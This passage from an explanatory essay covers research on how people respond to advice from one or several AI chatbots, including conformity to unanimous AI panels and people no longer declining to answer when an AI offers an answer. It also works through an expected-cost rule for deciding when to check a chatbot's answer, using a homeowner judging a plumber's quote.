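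That conclusion is less discouraging for someone without a record, because she doesn't know which model is best. A vote at least protects her from having picked a bad one. Disagreement between models is also a useful warning. Marcoccia and colleagues asked models what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. ChatGPT answered that she rides a scooter, Gemini that she has no car of her own, Claude that she drives a Toyota Auris, and Step 3.5 Flash that she drives a Fiat 500. She actually drives a Toyota Aygo. Anyone who had asked two of them would have known that something was wrong.

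### How people respond to a panel of AIs

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions with more AI advisors. In the main study, 260 people in Japan each judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

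Three AIs were better than one for incomes (74% right compared with 71%) and dating (median 68% compared with 64%), but not reliably better for reoffending. Five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task. The gain from three might be smaller with chatbots, because the researchers chose models for their varied predictions.

People responded strongly to unanimity. The table shows what participants with three advisors did when the majority disagreed with their first answer.

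| Task | Switched when the majority was right: unanimous | Switched when the majority was right: split 2–1 | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong: split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to stick with a right answer, but also much less likely to accept a correction. When five AIs split three to two, their advice didn't reliably improve people's accuracy.

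Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the effect of unanimity partly to pressure to conform, and some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority. But average ratings of pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 in every group, and people who felt more pressure switched reliably more often in only one of the nine groups. Unanimous panels were also right more often than the participants, so following them was mostly sensible.

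### When to check a source

A source outside the AI can settle a question that no amount of asking will, but looking for one takes effort. If a check is certain to catch an error, it is worth making when

chance of error × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose the homeowner thinks the chatbot is 78% likely to be right that £3,900 is a fair price. If it's wrong, she will overpay by £400. Phoning two more plumbers would take an hour, which she values at £20. The expected loss from not checking is 0.22 × £400 = £88, so she should phone. Phoning is worthwhile as long as the chance of error is above 5%. If she is buying a light bulb that has a 22% chance of being overpriced by £2, the expected loss is 44p, and she should just buy it.

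Most checks miss some errors, so she should multiply the left-hand side by the chance that the check would catch the error. If two phone calls would expose a bad price only half the time, they are worth £44, which is still more than they cost. Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" is almost free but may be worth almost nothing. A check is also worthless if no result would change her decision.

People seem to follow a rough version of this rule. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which users relied on an AI less when checking its recommendation took less mental effort than doing the task themselves. That is a reason to ask a chatbot for a link or a page number, which makes its answer easier to check.

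The link is only useful if she opens it. Claude cited the Internet Movie Car Database as its source for the claim that the Toyota Auris was Monica's. By Claude's account, the database rated the Auris as a car that a main character uses a great deal, which doesn't show that it was Monica's. Checking can also lead people to reject good advice. This probably happened to the online fact-checkers described earlier, who trusted what they found too much.

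### Saying "I don't know"

Sometimes it is best not to answer a question. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether people still decline to answer when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants answered the six film questions and could always decline by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box blank. Some had no AI, and others had access to one whose advice was nearly always wrong. They could ask for its advice in the first four experiments, and in the last it appeared automatically, like the AI summaries above search results.

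In the last three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
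| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, advice automatic, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, advice automatic, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with an AI almost stopped declining, and they got fewer questions right even though they answered more of them. Some must have given up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. They were also much surer of themselves. In the second experiment, the only one to ask about confidence, unpaid participants averaged 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it. (Being asked about confidence may have encouraged guessing, which could be why fewer people declined in that experiment.)

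Payment had modest effects on how often people declined, and these were about the same size with and without the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people decline more often and that the AI would blunt this effect. Payment more consistently improved the accuracy of people with the AI. It also made them ask for advice less often when they could choose whether to ask. In the third experiment, they asked on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Even so, the figures in the table imply that paid participants in that experiment would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it.

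Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and nobody told them the correct answers during the experiments. A confidence of 76 is about right for someone who thinks the AI is correct three quarters of the time, and she should expect to earn about 5 cents per question by answering and nothing by declining. The experiments show how completely a plausible answer can remove a person's sense that she doesn't know, but not that people would be wrong to answer with an ordinary chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people's rate of declining falls as much when the AI is usually right.

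A person who often declines to answer will pass up many answers that would have been right. With equal gains and losses, as in these experiments, she should answer whenever she is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, she needs to be surer, as with the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose for testing AI models.

The homeowner may no longer feel that she doesn't know once the chatbot has replied, so before she asks, she could decide how sure she would have to be to accept the plumber's offer today. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test this. If she needs to be 90% sure and is only 78% sure after reading the chatbot's answer, she should turn him down or make the phone calls, even though she may lose a fair price and spend another week in a cold house.
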